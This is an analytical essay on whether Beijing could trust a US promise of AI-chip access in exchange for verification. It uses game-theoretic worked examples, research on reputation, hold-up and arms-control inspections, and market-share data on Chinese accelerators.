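Suppose Washington stops supplying chips two years into a deal. Beijing sees the same result whatever the reason, but different reasons require different precautions.

The promise may have been a lie, made by a president who wanted the inspection data and never intended to keep supplying chips. Fearon treats this problem of hidden information separately from commitment. It arises because leaders know their own intentions and have an incentive to misrepresent them. Beijing could protect itself by learning more about the president, or by asking him to do something that a liar would lose too much by doing.

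A sincere promise of access might still be broken because circumstances change. A crisis over Taiwan might begin, or researchers might find a way to get much more out of old chips. The parties can write some of these events into the agreement in advance, so that a cutoff in a listed emergency breaks no promise. But they cannot list every such event, and a liar would also say that circumstances had changed. Since the clause on revoking licenses does not require BIS to give reasons, Beijing might never learn whether the promise had been sincere.

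A successor can end the deal even if the president who signed it kept his word. The new president promised nothing and may have campaigned against the agreement. Beijing could be sure the first president was sincere and still not know what the next one would do. Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind another among the reasons parties cannot commit. He also describes conflicts that begin because factions within a country cannot make firm deals with each other, and that would not occur if the country acted as one.

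Time inconsistency, in Kydland and Prescott's sense, can arise even when the promise is honest, the same president is in office and nothing unforeseen has happened. The only change is that the buyer has now done its part.

### What it takes to keep supplying

A repeated game makes the incentives easier to see. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose the supplier gains a net 4 a year while the deal holds, from verification and sales minus what it loses by strengthening a rival. If it accepts a year's verification and then withholds the chips, it gains 7 that year, but the buyer refuses all further verification and the supplier gains only 1 a year after that. Let *d* be the supplier's discount factor, the value today of a gain of 1 that arrives next year. A patient government might have a *d* of 0.95, while one that cares only about this year has a *d* of 0.

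Keeping the deal for good is worth 4 + 4*d* + 4*d*² + …, which adds up to 4/(1 − *d*). Cutting off supply is worth 7 + *d*/(1 − *d*). The supplier therefore keeps its promise only if

4/(1 − *d*) ≥ 7 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 4 ≥ 7 − 6*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. In general, the minimum *d* is the extra gain from cheating divided by the drop in payoff after the cheating year, which here is (7 − 4)/(7 − 1).

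A government at the threshold would value next year's gains half as much as this year's, and most governments are more patient than that. On these numbers, the supplier that made the promise will usually keep it.

Now add a chance *q*, each year, that a successor ends the deal and leaves the supplier with 1 a year. It helps to count only what the supplier gets above that fallback of 1. Keeping the deal brings an extra 3 this year, and an extra 3 in each later year if the deal is still alive, for a total of 3/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)). Cheating brings an extra 6 once. Keeping is better if

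3/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)) ≥ 6, which simplifies to *d*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5.

If *q* is 0.25, *d* must be at least 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. The chance that a later government will break the deal makes the present one more willing to break it first, because it has less to lose by doing so.

| Yearly chance that a successor ends the deal | Lowest discount factor at which the supplier keeps supplying | Chance that access survives four years |
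|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The last column matters more to the buyer. When *q* is 0.25, a supplier with a discount factor of 0.9 passes the test easily and will never cheat. But the probability that access lasts four years, the normal life of an export license, is only 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Beijing could therefore be right to trust the president and still expect to lose access to the chips within that time.

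A constant yearly risk is a simplification, because American presidents usually leave office on known dates. But Washington also reversed its policy on the H20 and the H200 without a change of president, so *q* should cover changes of mind as well as elections. Given those reversals, a *q* of 0.25 doesn't look pessimistic, although Washington had promised Beijing nothing in those cases.

The promise is also harder to believe when the buyer knows when a president will leave office. A president who counted only gains during his own time in office would cut off supply in his final year, because he would gain 7 by doing so and only 4 by continuing. A buyer that expected this would refuse inspections that year. The president would then have no reason to keep supplying chips the year before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year. Real presidents also care about their party and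 their place in history, so the deal may not collapse completely, but a president's self-interest would be a weak guarantee in the last year or two of a term.

The result also depends heavily on how much the supplier gains by cutting off chips. If a crisis raised that gain from 7 to 10, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 with no risk from successors, and would be 0.89 with *q* at 0.25. If the gain were above 13 and *q* were still 0.25, no supplier would keep the promise, however patient.

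### Would a reputation hold the supplier to its word?

The usual reply is that a supplier that cheats will find it hard to make deals with anyone. The example already includes the loss of the buyer's future cooperation. Damage to relations with other countries would strengthen the supplier's incentive to keep its promise. If that damage cut the supplier's yearly gain after a cutoff from 1 to −1, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

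Lending to governments offers useful evidence because investors have limited means of forcing a state to pay. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz (2007) studies three centuries of this lending and argues that concern for reputation sustains both lending and repayment. In his account, investors raise or lower their opinion of a government when it acts against their expectations. *Debt Default and History*, a review of the book, explains that governments in his model have different preferences, so investors try to work out what type of borrower they face.

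But reputation works only if losing it hurts. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, point out that good relations with bankers bring only passing benefits to a country that can save adequately whatever its past conduct, and that such benefits cannot support borrowing. They think reputation can do more when a country has a great many relationships built on trust. For the chip supplier, the equivalent of savings is any other way of getting what verification provides. If satellites and spies could tell Washington most of what the inspectors had, the yearly payoff after a cutoff might be 3 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. With a 25 percent yearly risk from successors, no amount of patience would then make the promise credible.

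It is also unclear how many of Washington's other relationships a cutoff would damage. Governments in Malaysia or Singapore, whose data centers depend on American licenses, might take it as a warning. Others might see it as a dispute between rivals that doesn't affect them, and some would welcome it.

### Whose reputation is it?

If a reputation belongs to the country, each president inherits it and has a reason to protect it, but a leader's personal reputation does not pass to his successor. Most research has assumed that reputation belongs to the country. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, examined 42 prominent works on reputation and found that 69 percent attached it to the country and 21 percent to the leader.

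They then ran two survey experiments. In the first, 1,804 Americans recruited online read about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. The researchers varied at random whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether the same leader had been in charge then, whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. Participants estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

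A record of standing firm raised the estimated chance that country A would do so again from 35 to 80 percent. Some of that effect remained after a change of leader. Where leaders had complete control, the record added 28 percentage points if a different leader had made it and 51 if the current leader had, so a little over half of the effect did not depend on which leader had made the record. Where leaders had very little control, the record added 16 points more if the current leader had made it than if a different leader had.

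The second experiment used a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran to test whether the effects held in a realistic setting where people already had opinions. Past firmness raised the estimated chance that Iran would stand firm from 32 to 66 percent. The part of the effect tied to the leader shrank to 5 points for a weak leader and 11 for a strong one.

Renshon and colleagues conclude that reputation attaches to whoever has the most influence over the decision. They expect a democracy's reputation to depend more on its individual leader in fields such as national security, where leaders face fewer constraints, than in fields such as monetary policy. Chip licensing looks like one of the fields that depend more on the leader, because the executive acts largely on its own.

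These experiments measured beliefs about resolve, meaning willingness to stand firm in a confrontation. A country known for resolve can still have a poor reputation for keeping promises. The participants were also members of the American public, not Chinese officials. The researchers argue that officials would show the pattern more strongly because they would reason more carefully, but they did not test any officials.

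Studies using other methods reach similar conclusions. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, model states that refuse to deal with a leader who has cheated them but will start again with the next one. In their example, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq, then quickly offered money and trade when he died in 1999, although his son's accession suggested little substantive change. In *Punishing the Prince*, they extend the idea to sovereign debt, trade, sanctions and crises, and find marked differences between democracies and autocracies. Renshon and colleagues cite three studies as finding stronger leader effects in more authoritarian countries, including McGillivray and Smith's earlier study of trade between pairs of states, *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading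 Relations Between States* (2004).

Giving each new leader a fresh start helps cooperation recover, but it weakens the penalty for cheating. In the earlier example, if successors never end a working deal but the buyer forgives the supplier as soon as the cheating leader leaves, with a chance *r* each year, the condition for keeping the promise becomes *d*(1 − *r*) ≥ 0.5, the same as before with *r* in place of *q*. A country whose leaders change often would suffer only briefly for what one of them did. McGillivray and Smith argue that citizens who want cooperation back have a reason to remove the leader who cheated, which helps compensate for the weaker penalty. That effect is weak here because American voters are unlikely to remove a president for denying chips to China, and several members of Congress have campaigned for doing so.

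*Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports growing agreement among scholars that reputations attach to both states and leaders, and adds that foreign observers also judge leaders by their domestic choices. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a chapter by the political scientist Danielle Lupton, describes a survey experiment in which the state's reputation and its interest in the issue were the only background factors that consistently influenced how participants judged a new leader. So a new president who promised chips would probably inherit some of the distrust left by earlier reversals, and would find it easier to convince Beijing if the United States clearly gained from selling.

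### Why a rival may discount good behavior

Scholars still disagree about whether governments learn much from one another's past. A roundtable on Lupton's book in RJISSF, a forum for research on international security, describes two extreme views. One is that past actions reveal a fixed disposition, and the other is that behavior depends so much on the issue at hand that past actions reveal little. Renshon and colleagues report that two earlier researchers, Snyder and Diesing, found "massive evidence" that leaders believe others judge them by their record, but little evidence that leaders judge others that way. Renshon and colleagues suspect that relying on documents hides some of the effect, since officials seldom write down what everyone takes for granted.

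A simpler reason to discount a good record is that years without serious temptation reveal little about the supplier. Suppose Beijing thinks the supplier is equally likely to be steadfast or fair-weather. A steadfast supplier never cuts off chips, while a fair-weather one does so the first time it is seriously tempted, which has a 10 percent chance of happening each year. A steadfast supplier would certainly keep supplying chips for four years, and a fair-weather one would do so with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Four years of uninterrupted supply should therefore raise Beijing's confidence that the supplier is steadfast from 50 percent to only about 60 percent. If a crisis then seriously tempted the supplier and the chips kept arriving, Beijing would know it was steadfast. This fits Tomz's view that reputations change when governments do something unexpected.

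A rival may also distrust a record of prompt delivery, because a supplier that plans to cut off access when it hurts most would deliver promptly until then. A record of supplying H20s, which Washington regards as less sensitive, may not predict how the supplier would treat better chips, which it would be more tempted to withhold. Allies have much less reason to worry, because they share many of the supplier's interests and can assume that most crises will bring them closer to it. A promise to China, however, would likely be tested during a crisis between China and the United States.

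### When the power to revoke does little harm

All of these difficulties arise only if the supplier will want to break its promise. Fearon's definition of the commitment problem requires an incentive to renege, and Powell likewise pairs the inability to commit with an incentive not to follow through. A supplier that can revoke licenses but has no reason to is reliable even if nothing obliges it to keep its promise.

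If cutting off chips in the example brought the supplier only 3.5 in the first year instead of 7, doing so would leave it worse off from the first day. It would keep its promise even if it cared nothing for the future. The deal would then be consistent in Kydland and Prescott's sense, since the supplier's best plan would also be its best choice at each moment. If cutting off chips still brought 7 but the deal were worth 6 a year to the supplier instead of 4, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17.

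So Beijing needs to know whether the American interest in selling is large and whether the next president would share it. Verification can help if the supplier keeps needing new inspections. If the supplier learned everything valuable on the first inspection, it would have little reason to keep offering chips in exchange for more. But it would need next year's inspection as much as this year's if the information went out of date as the buyer moved its chips and added to its stock. Location checks go out of date in this way, because a chip may have moved since last year's check.

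Revenue and market share, the interests behind the current sales, look less durable. Opponents in both parties think the sales harm national security, so a new president or Congress could reasonably conclude that the country gains more by stopping them. A buyer who estimated a 5 percent risk of revocation each year would expect an 81 percent chance of keeping access for four years, compared with 32 percent if the yearly risk were 25 percent. The law on revocation is the same in both cases, and the difference in risk comes from how widely Americans agree that they benefit from the trade. A deal that gave Washington verification it valued could widen that agreement, but only after China had accepted the first inspections.

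## What does a buyer risk by accepting verification first?

China would have to accept verification before it received most of the chips. Its companies would install hardware that responds to location checks, or its government would let inspectors into data centers, while deliveries stretched over several years. This would expose China to hold-up, where one party uses the other's sunk investment to extract better terms after the deal has begun. The United States could do this just by threatening to end the deal.

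### A printing press with one customer

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use a printing press to illustrate the problem. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. That just covers the $1,500 a day it costs to run the press and the $4,000 a day the owner needs to recover what he paid for it. The next best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can plead poor sales and cut his payment to a little over $3,500. The owner will do better to accept than to switch customers, though he loses almost $2,000 a day. Klein and colleagues call this sum an appropriable quasi rent, the part of an asset's earnings that depends on one particular partner. With no second publisher, the owner could lose up to $3,000 a day before he would do better to move the press.

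The owner, in turn, can threaten to remove the press, and a newspaper that misses several issues may lose more than it could recover in court. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses. Book publishers can wait longer and use a printer anywhere in the country, so they generally hire one.

Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, traces hold-up to three conditions that must occur together: people cannot foresee everything, some will exploit an opening, and the investment would lose value if the deal ended early. If nobody were opportunistic, for example, a general promise to deal fairly would cover whatever the contract left out. Neither Washington nor Beijing can foresee the next four years or count on the other's goodwill, so the size of China's risk depends on how much value its investment would keep if Washington cut off chip access.

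A contract also leaves open who decides the matters it doesn't mention. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) call the power to decide these matters the residual rights of control and assign it to the owner of the asset. If a contract covers only one print run and the book sells better than expected, the owner of the press decides whether to print more and can charge accordingly. In a chip deal, BIS would hold these rights over future deliveries, since it can revoke a license without giving a reason. The rights would also cover which chips are supplied. A promise to supply the H200 is worth less each year as newer models appear, and Washington could set its own terms for an upgrade.

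In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides always renegotiate to an efficient outcome, but each invests too little beforehand because it expects to lose part of the return. An access-for-verification deal could go wrong in this way even if neither side broke it. Washington might deliver every promised chip, but China, expecting further demands later, might have offered only location checks.

### What China would sink

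Some of the investment would still be useful, since buildings, power connections and much of the cooling equipment could serve Huawei's chips after some rebuilding. Software would transfer less well. *2025上半年大陸伺服器市場 規模倍增*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, summarizes a report on the first half of 2025 by the market-research firm IDC. IDC listed several difficulties with Chinese chips, including limited access to advanced manufacturing, immature hardware and software, slow migration by developers, and doubts about the stability of large clusters.

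Buying American chips would also slow China's development of its own. A chipmaker needs customers to fund its next design and find the faults in its current one, so Huawei gains less from a data center that installs H200s. China could resume its domestic program after a cutoff, but it could not recover the orders and experience its chipmakers missed during the years of imports.

Disclosure is the only part of a buyer's investment in verification that is entirely unrecoverable. The buyer can stop reporting, but it can't take back what the other government has already learned. How much this matters depends on what the reports contain. Chip locations soon go out of date, but a large data center's site, power supply and operating practices may stay the same for a decade.

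### What inspectors learn besides compliance

States often refuse verification even though it should in principle help both sides, since a state that keeps its word gains by proving it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because the inspections that prove compliance also reveal information that would help the inspecting state in a conflict.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. Monitoring must be close enough that the first state would expect to be caught cheating, but must not give the second so large an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. If the minimum openness needed to deter cheating exceeds the maximum that keeps the monitor in the deal, no level of openness will work. Roughly, each state must also get at least as much from the deal as it could by breaking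 it, the monitor by turning on an opened rival and the rival by shutting out the inspectors and then arming. If those two amounts add up to more than everything there is to share, no division of the benefits can keep both sides in the deal.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, no matter how tempting it was to cheat or how slowly the monitor could respond. The obstacle to agreement is therefore that the monitor can't credibly promise not to exploit what else it learns.

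Their main example is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 yet kept obstructing inspectors. To verify disarmament, inspectors had to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also had to interview the security office that both concealed the weapons programs and guarded him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic enemies, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly read the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Postwar investigators instead attributed it to Saddam wanting Iran and others to think he still had the weapons. The case therefore rests partly on how one reads his motives, though recordings of his meetings show officials worrying about what inspections would do to the regime's security.

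Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection. A Chinese company or ministry could have a similar reason to keep inspectors out if its clusters worked less well than it claimed.

The severity of the problem depends on what else is near the thing inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman expect more trouble when the restricted activity is small or looks like civilian work, and when the state is generally secretive. By that standard, checks on what chips compute would cause the most trouble, because the same data center may serve shoppers, researchers and the military. An inspector who reads serial numbers learns the building's location, entrances and layout. A location check accurate to 50 miles gives an attacker very little. This ranking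 is an inference from weapons inspections, because nobody seems to have measured what on-chip verification would disclose in practice.

Negotiators have sometimes narrowed an inspection until both sides could accept it. In talks during the 1980s on removing medium-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The treaty that followed gave each side much more limited access. For one Soviet factory, American planners devised a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. They knew they might miss some violations. A similar design for chips would confirm one agreed fact and withhold all other information.

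Coe and Vaynman also suggest an outside monitor that would report only whether the state had complied, if both sides trusted it. In a later book, summarized in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues that the uncertainty around a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Turnover in Washington may therefore not always deter Beijing from a deal.

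### Chips delivered and chips still to come

If Washington cuts off a Chinese buyer, each side keeps what it has already received. The buyer keeps the chips in its data centers, which Washington cannot easily reach, but Washington can stop next year's chips, spare parts, software updates and technical support. Washington keeps the information the buyer has disclosed.

China is most exposed at the start of a deal, when it has disclosed a lot and received little. Suppose a deal delivers 100,000 chips a year, each useful for five years. If Washington ended it after the first delivery, China would have received only 100,000 chips in return for opening its data centers. After the fifth delivery, China would have 500,000 chips. If Washington ended the deal then, China would lose a fifth of its capacity in the first year, and the last chips would keep working for five years.

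China could also exploit the same arithmetic. After five deliveries, it could expel the inspectors, forgo the next 100,000 chips and use the other 400,000 however it liked. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitored state can likewise close itself to inspection and then cheat openly, instead of cheating in secret. Closing first brings punishment sooner, but it prevents the other side from striking while its inspectors are still inside. A state that thought inspections had made it vulnerable would prefer to close first.

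China can foresee a cutoff, and the United States can foresee that China would keep any chips already delivered. The United States therefore has a reason to deliver slowly and learn as much as possible early, while China has a reason to seek fast delivery and reveal little at first. Chips that needed a new code from abroad every few months could change this balance, because the supplier could stop every chip it had delivered from working by withholding the code. China would presumably want a much firmer promise before installing such chips.

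### At what risk would China refuse?

An invented example gives the shape of the decision. Accepting verification costs China 12, all of it at the start, for the disclosures, the new software and the domestic chips it puts off. Access is worth 3 a year more than making do without American chips. China values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's, and each year there is a chance *q* that Washington ends access for good. The first year's chips arrive for certain. The expected value of access is then

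3 + 3 × 0.9(1 − *q*) + 3 × 0.9²(1 − *q*)² + … = 3/(1 − 0.9(1 − *q*)).

| Yearly chance of a cutoff | Expected value of access | Value minus the cost of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.05 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.10 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.167 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 9.2 | −2.8 |
| 0.50 | 5.5 | −6.5 |

China should refuse once the yearly risk exceeds one in six. That holds however much it trusts the president who made the offer.

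The table assumes that Washington either honors the deal or ends it, but Washington could also keep the deal and demand more, which is known as hold-up. Once China has given up the 12, it will accept any new demand that leaves access worth more than nothing. Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, notes that theorists often assume the opportunistic party captures half the value of the other's investment. If Washington took half of each year's benefit, perhaps through a higher tariff or wider inspections, access would be worth 1.5 a year. China would still gain if there were no risk of a cutoff, since 1.5 a year forever is worth 15, but it would have to refuse if the yearly risk were above about 3 percent. China's expectation of such demands could do as much to prevent a deal as its fear that Washington will end it.

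China's position improves if it can recover something after a cutoff. Delivered chips keep working, and the buildings can house other hardware. If the chips and buildings were worth 4 at the time of the cutoff, China could tolerate a yearly cutoff risk of 25 percent. So a buyer might accept a deal that delivered chips early and asked for disclosures that soon go out of date, even if it trusted the United States no more than before.

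Williamson argues that a party that invests without a safeguard, such as a payment due on early termination, will charge more than a party that has one. Without a safeguard, China would ask for more chips, or better ones, in return for the same inspections.

### How buyers protect themselves

Klein and colleagues expect a party that fears hold-up to hold larger inventories, keep standby facilities and make investments that aren't tied to one partner. They note in a footnote that the same logic applies to private investment in politically unstable countries. In their account, the surest protection is to own the asset, as newspapers own their presses.

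The satellite industry offers one precedent involving an American export control. Congress reclassified commercial communications satellites as munitions in 1998, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then built a supply chain without American parts and advertised their satellites as "ITAR-free", referring to the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the change, tells this story in a Townhall opinion piece arguing against new chip controls. He says reform took nearly 15 years but gives no figures for lost sales. Buyers had to fear the ordinary burden of the rules as well as a sudden cutoff.

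China's purchases of AI accelerators show hedging on a much larger scale. According to IDC, the Chinese market totaled about 4 million chips in 2025. Chinese companies made 1.65 million of them, or nearly 41 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, links the shift to Beijing's growing caution about foreign chips after successive rounds of American controls. The 2025 company figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, and those for the first half of 2026 come from Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, a Reuters account of IDC's data.

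| Maker | Chips shipped in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Chips shipped, January–June 2026 | Share, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| All makers | about 4 million | 100% | 2.008 million | 100% |

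Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, a drop of 44 percent. Over the same period, shipments of accelerators other than graphics processors rose by about 450,000, or nearly 80 percent, and four Chinese companies (Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon) made 95 percent of these accelerators. By number, Chinese chips replaced most of what Nvidia stopped supplying, but these counts don't measure computing power because they treat weak and strong chips alike.

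Huawei's growth is less steady than the annual comparison suggests. It shipped just over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, so shipments must have jumped to about 500,000 in the second half, soon after Washington restricted the H20. They then rose only around an eighth, to 572,000, in the first half of 2026.

Other estimates differ widely. The investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 40 percent in 2025 and forecast 8 percent for 2026, while Jensen Huang said in May that it was zero. IDC's 678,000 is hard to reconcile with congressional records showing that suppliers had shipped none of the newly approved chips by May 11. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, so the total may include smuggled chips or weaker ones that need no license.

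Tom's Hardware describes a "dual-track" plan in which Chinese data centers buy from Huawei and Cambricon while Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent design chips for themselves. The internet companies would then depend less on outside chip suppliers.

### Would China build its own chips anyway?

Beijing's other possible motive for limiting imports, protecting Chinese chipmakers, could explain these figures even if Beijing does not fear a cutoff. The forecasts for 2026 lend this some support. In December 2025, as Trump was moving to allow H200 exports to China, the research firm TrendForce (2025) expected Chinese makers to take about half of China's high-end chip market in 2026 and imports such as the H200 to take nearly 30 percent. By August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the Chinese share at nearly 90 percent. Washington loosened its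 controls between the two forecasts, yet Beijing kept steering companies toward domestic chips.

But that easing is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a reliable promise, since Washington could have reversed it at any time. Beijing responded as one would expect from a buyer that thought the risk of a cutoff was well above one in six. IDC's analysts wrote in 2025 that American tariffs and chip limits had made domestic substitution more urgent, which implies that the program was already under way and that the controls accelerated it.

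The acceleration may be hard to undo, because the hedge is a sunk investment too. Once Chinese companies have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they would have to rewrite it again to switch back. Tiahrt makes this argument about customers in general, and it holds even if one rejects his view of the controls. A promise that would have slowed China's program in 2022 might not slow it now.

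Even if China were certain to build its own chips, it could still want the deal. In the worked example, if improving domestic chips reduced the value of American access by a tenth each year, the highest yearly risk China could accept would fall from 17 percent to about 7. But if China would build its own chips regardless, the deal wouldn't delay them, so the cost of delay would disappear. If that cost accounted for 3 of the 12, the acceptable risk would go back up to about 18 percent. The two effects roughly cancel with these numbers, but with others either could be larger.

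Domestic chips also give China a fallback, as the second publisher did for the owner of the press. The better Huawei's chips get, the less Washington can extract by threatening to stop supply, and the safer it becomes for Beijing to accept inspectors. Better domestic chips also reduce what Beijing would give up to get American ones. For now, American chips are still enough better to matter, at least for training large models, for which Beijing has let companies buy some H200s. TrendForce expects Washington to keep allowing sales of chips one or two generations behind the best. If Huawei's chips improve faster than the American chips on offer, access will lose its value to China even if Washington never revokes a license.

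## Can the supplier keep the power to punish cheating and still be trusted?

Washington could remove much of China's fear of a cutoff by giving up the power to revoke licenses, but then China could cheat without penalty. A workable deal would have to let Washington punish cheating while protecting China from a cutoff if it complied. Whether a deal can do both depends on which grounds for revocation it allows and who decides whether they have been met.

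### Why a supplier wants licenses it can revoke

Verification needs a penalty for cheating, and for Washington that means withholding chips. If inspectors found 5,000 H200s missing from a data center in Shenzhen, Washington could refuse to send more, but it could not arrest the operator or fine a Chinese ministry.

Controls also have to change with technology, as the renting of chips abroad showed. BIS justified its November 2026 rule by citing advances in cloud computing that had made American hardware easier to use remotely. Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, had defended a looser policy on H200 sales in similar terms, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology," according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If Washington had promised in October 2022 to add no restrictions for four years, it could not have closed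 the rental route until October 2026.

A company might buy chips for an online shop and let a weapons laboratory use them remotely a year later. Location checks would not detect this, because the chips would not have moved. Washington would more likely learn of it from a spy or an intercepted message, and might be unable to prove it without exposing the source. If it had to prove every breach openly, it could end up supplying a program it knew to be military.

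These are good reasons for Washington to keep some power to revoke licenses, but they don't justify all the power it has now, much of which it can use regardless of how the buyer behaves.

### A threat needs a promise attached

In 1966 Thomas Schelling explained why a broader power to punish can deter less. In his example, the threat "One more step and I shoot" gives someone a reason to stop only if it comes with the assurance "And if you stop I won't." Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that later scholars studied threats closely but neglected assurances. Monteiro wrote in a separate commentary that America's foes must believe they will suffer "if and only if they defy us."

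Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese buyer gains 4 by cheating and loses 10 if Washington cuts it off. If it cheats, its expected payoff is 4 minus 10 times the chance that Washington cuts off cheaters. If it complies, it gains nothing extra and expects to lose 10 times the chance that Washington cuts off compliant buyers. The buyer therefore does better by complying only if cheating raises the chance of a cutoff by more than 40 percentage points.

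| Chance of cutoff for a cheater | Chance of cutoff for a compliant buyer | Expected result of cheating | Expected result of complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | −5 | −6 | Cheat |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −5 | −1 | Comply |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | −6 | −6 | Either |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | −2 | −1 | Comply |

In the first row, Washington punishes nine cheaters in ten, and the buyer still does better by cheating because it would probably lose access even if it complied. Punishing every cheater would only make cheating and complying equally attractive. In the last row, Washington punishes far fewer cheaters, but the threat deters cheating because a compliant buyer is fairly likely to keep its access.

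A harsher penalty can partly make up for a weak assurance. If the chance of a cutoff is 0.9 for a buyer that cheats and 0.6 for one that complies, the buyer would comply if it stood to lose more than about 13.3 from a cutoff. But at that level a compliant buyer would still expect to lose 8, which is a strong reason not to sign the deal.

Discretionary revocation raises the risk for compliant buyers. At the 25 percent yearly risk of reversal used earlier, a compliant buyer would lose access within four years with a probability of about 0.68. The gap between the two chances could then never reach 0.4, so the threat would not deter cheating in this example, however good the inspectors were. (This leaves out the extra years of supply that a cheater might lose by being caught early.)

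Cebul and colleagues tested the role of assurances in a March 2018 survey experiment. They asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region and whether China had honored an earlier island deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Participants who read that China had honored the deal were about 13 percent less willing to resist. They trusted China's assurance more and took its threat just as seriously.

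Chinese military superiority raised participants' belief in the threat by about 0.4 points and lowered their belief in the assurance by about 0.2, both on five-point scales. The drop fits the study's argument that a stronger state is more likely to come back with further demands. Participants were still more willing to give in to a stronger China. But the typical participant thought China only "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so greater power could make the threat more convincing. Washington has less room to do this with chips because it has already cut off supplies to China, so extra power to revoke would mostly weaken its assurance. The experiment asked members of the American public about a military dispute, so it is only indirect evidence about how Chinese officials would judge a trade in chips.

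Using a formal model, Kydd and McManus argue more narrowly in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* that threats are useful in a wide range of disputes, but assurances are necessary only where war would otherwise result. Similarly, a buyer with little to lose by complying might accept a chip deal without much assurance, for example if it had to report only which city its chips were in.

### How a compliant buyer can still lose access

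Powerful states often fail to get their way with threats. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a 2025 book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, cites studies that put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on how one counts. Pauly's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) attributes many such failures to an "assurance dilemma," in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe the promise not to carry it out if the target complies.

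The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes three ways even a sincere government may punish a target that has complied, and all three could happen in a chip deal.

The supplier may use the same penalty to enforce several demands, so meeting one of them may not end the penalty. South Africa refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. Washington also has complaints about China's trade practices, hacking and human rights record, and could withhold chips over any of them. Pauly proposes giving each demand its own penalty. Washington would then withhold the deal's chips only for breaches of the verification terms, and would respond to hacking in some other way.

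Someone else may impose the penalty. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration tried to separate the nuclear question from apartheid, but Congress then passed comprehensive sanctions. In a chip deal, the spoiler could again be Congress, or the committee that runs the Entity List. Pauly advises governments to win spoilers over, compensate them or keep them out of the negotiations.

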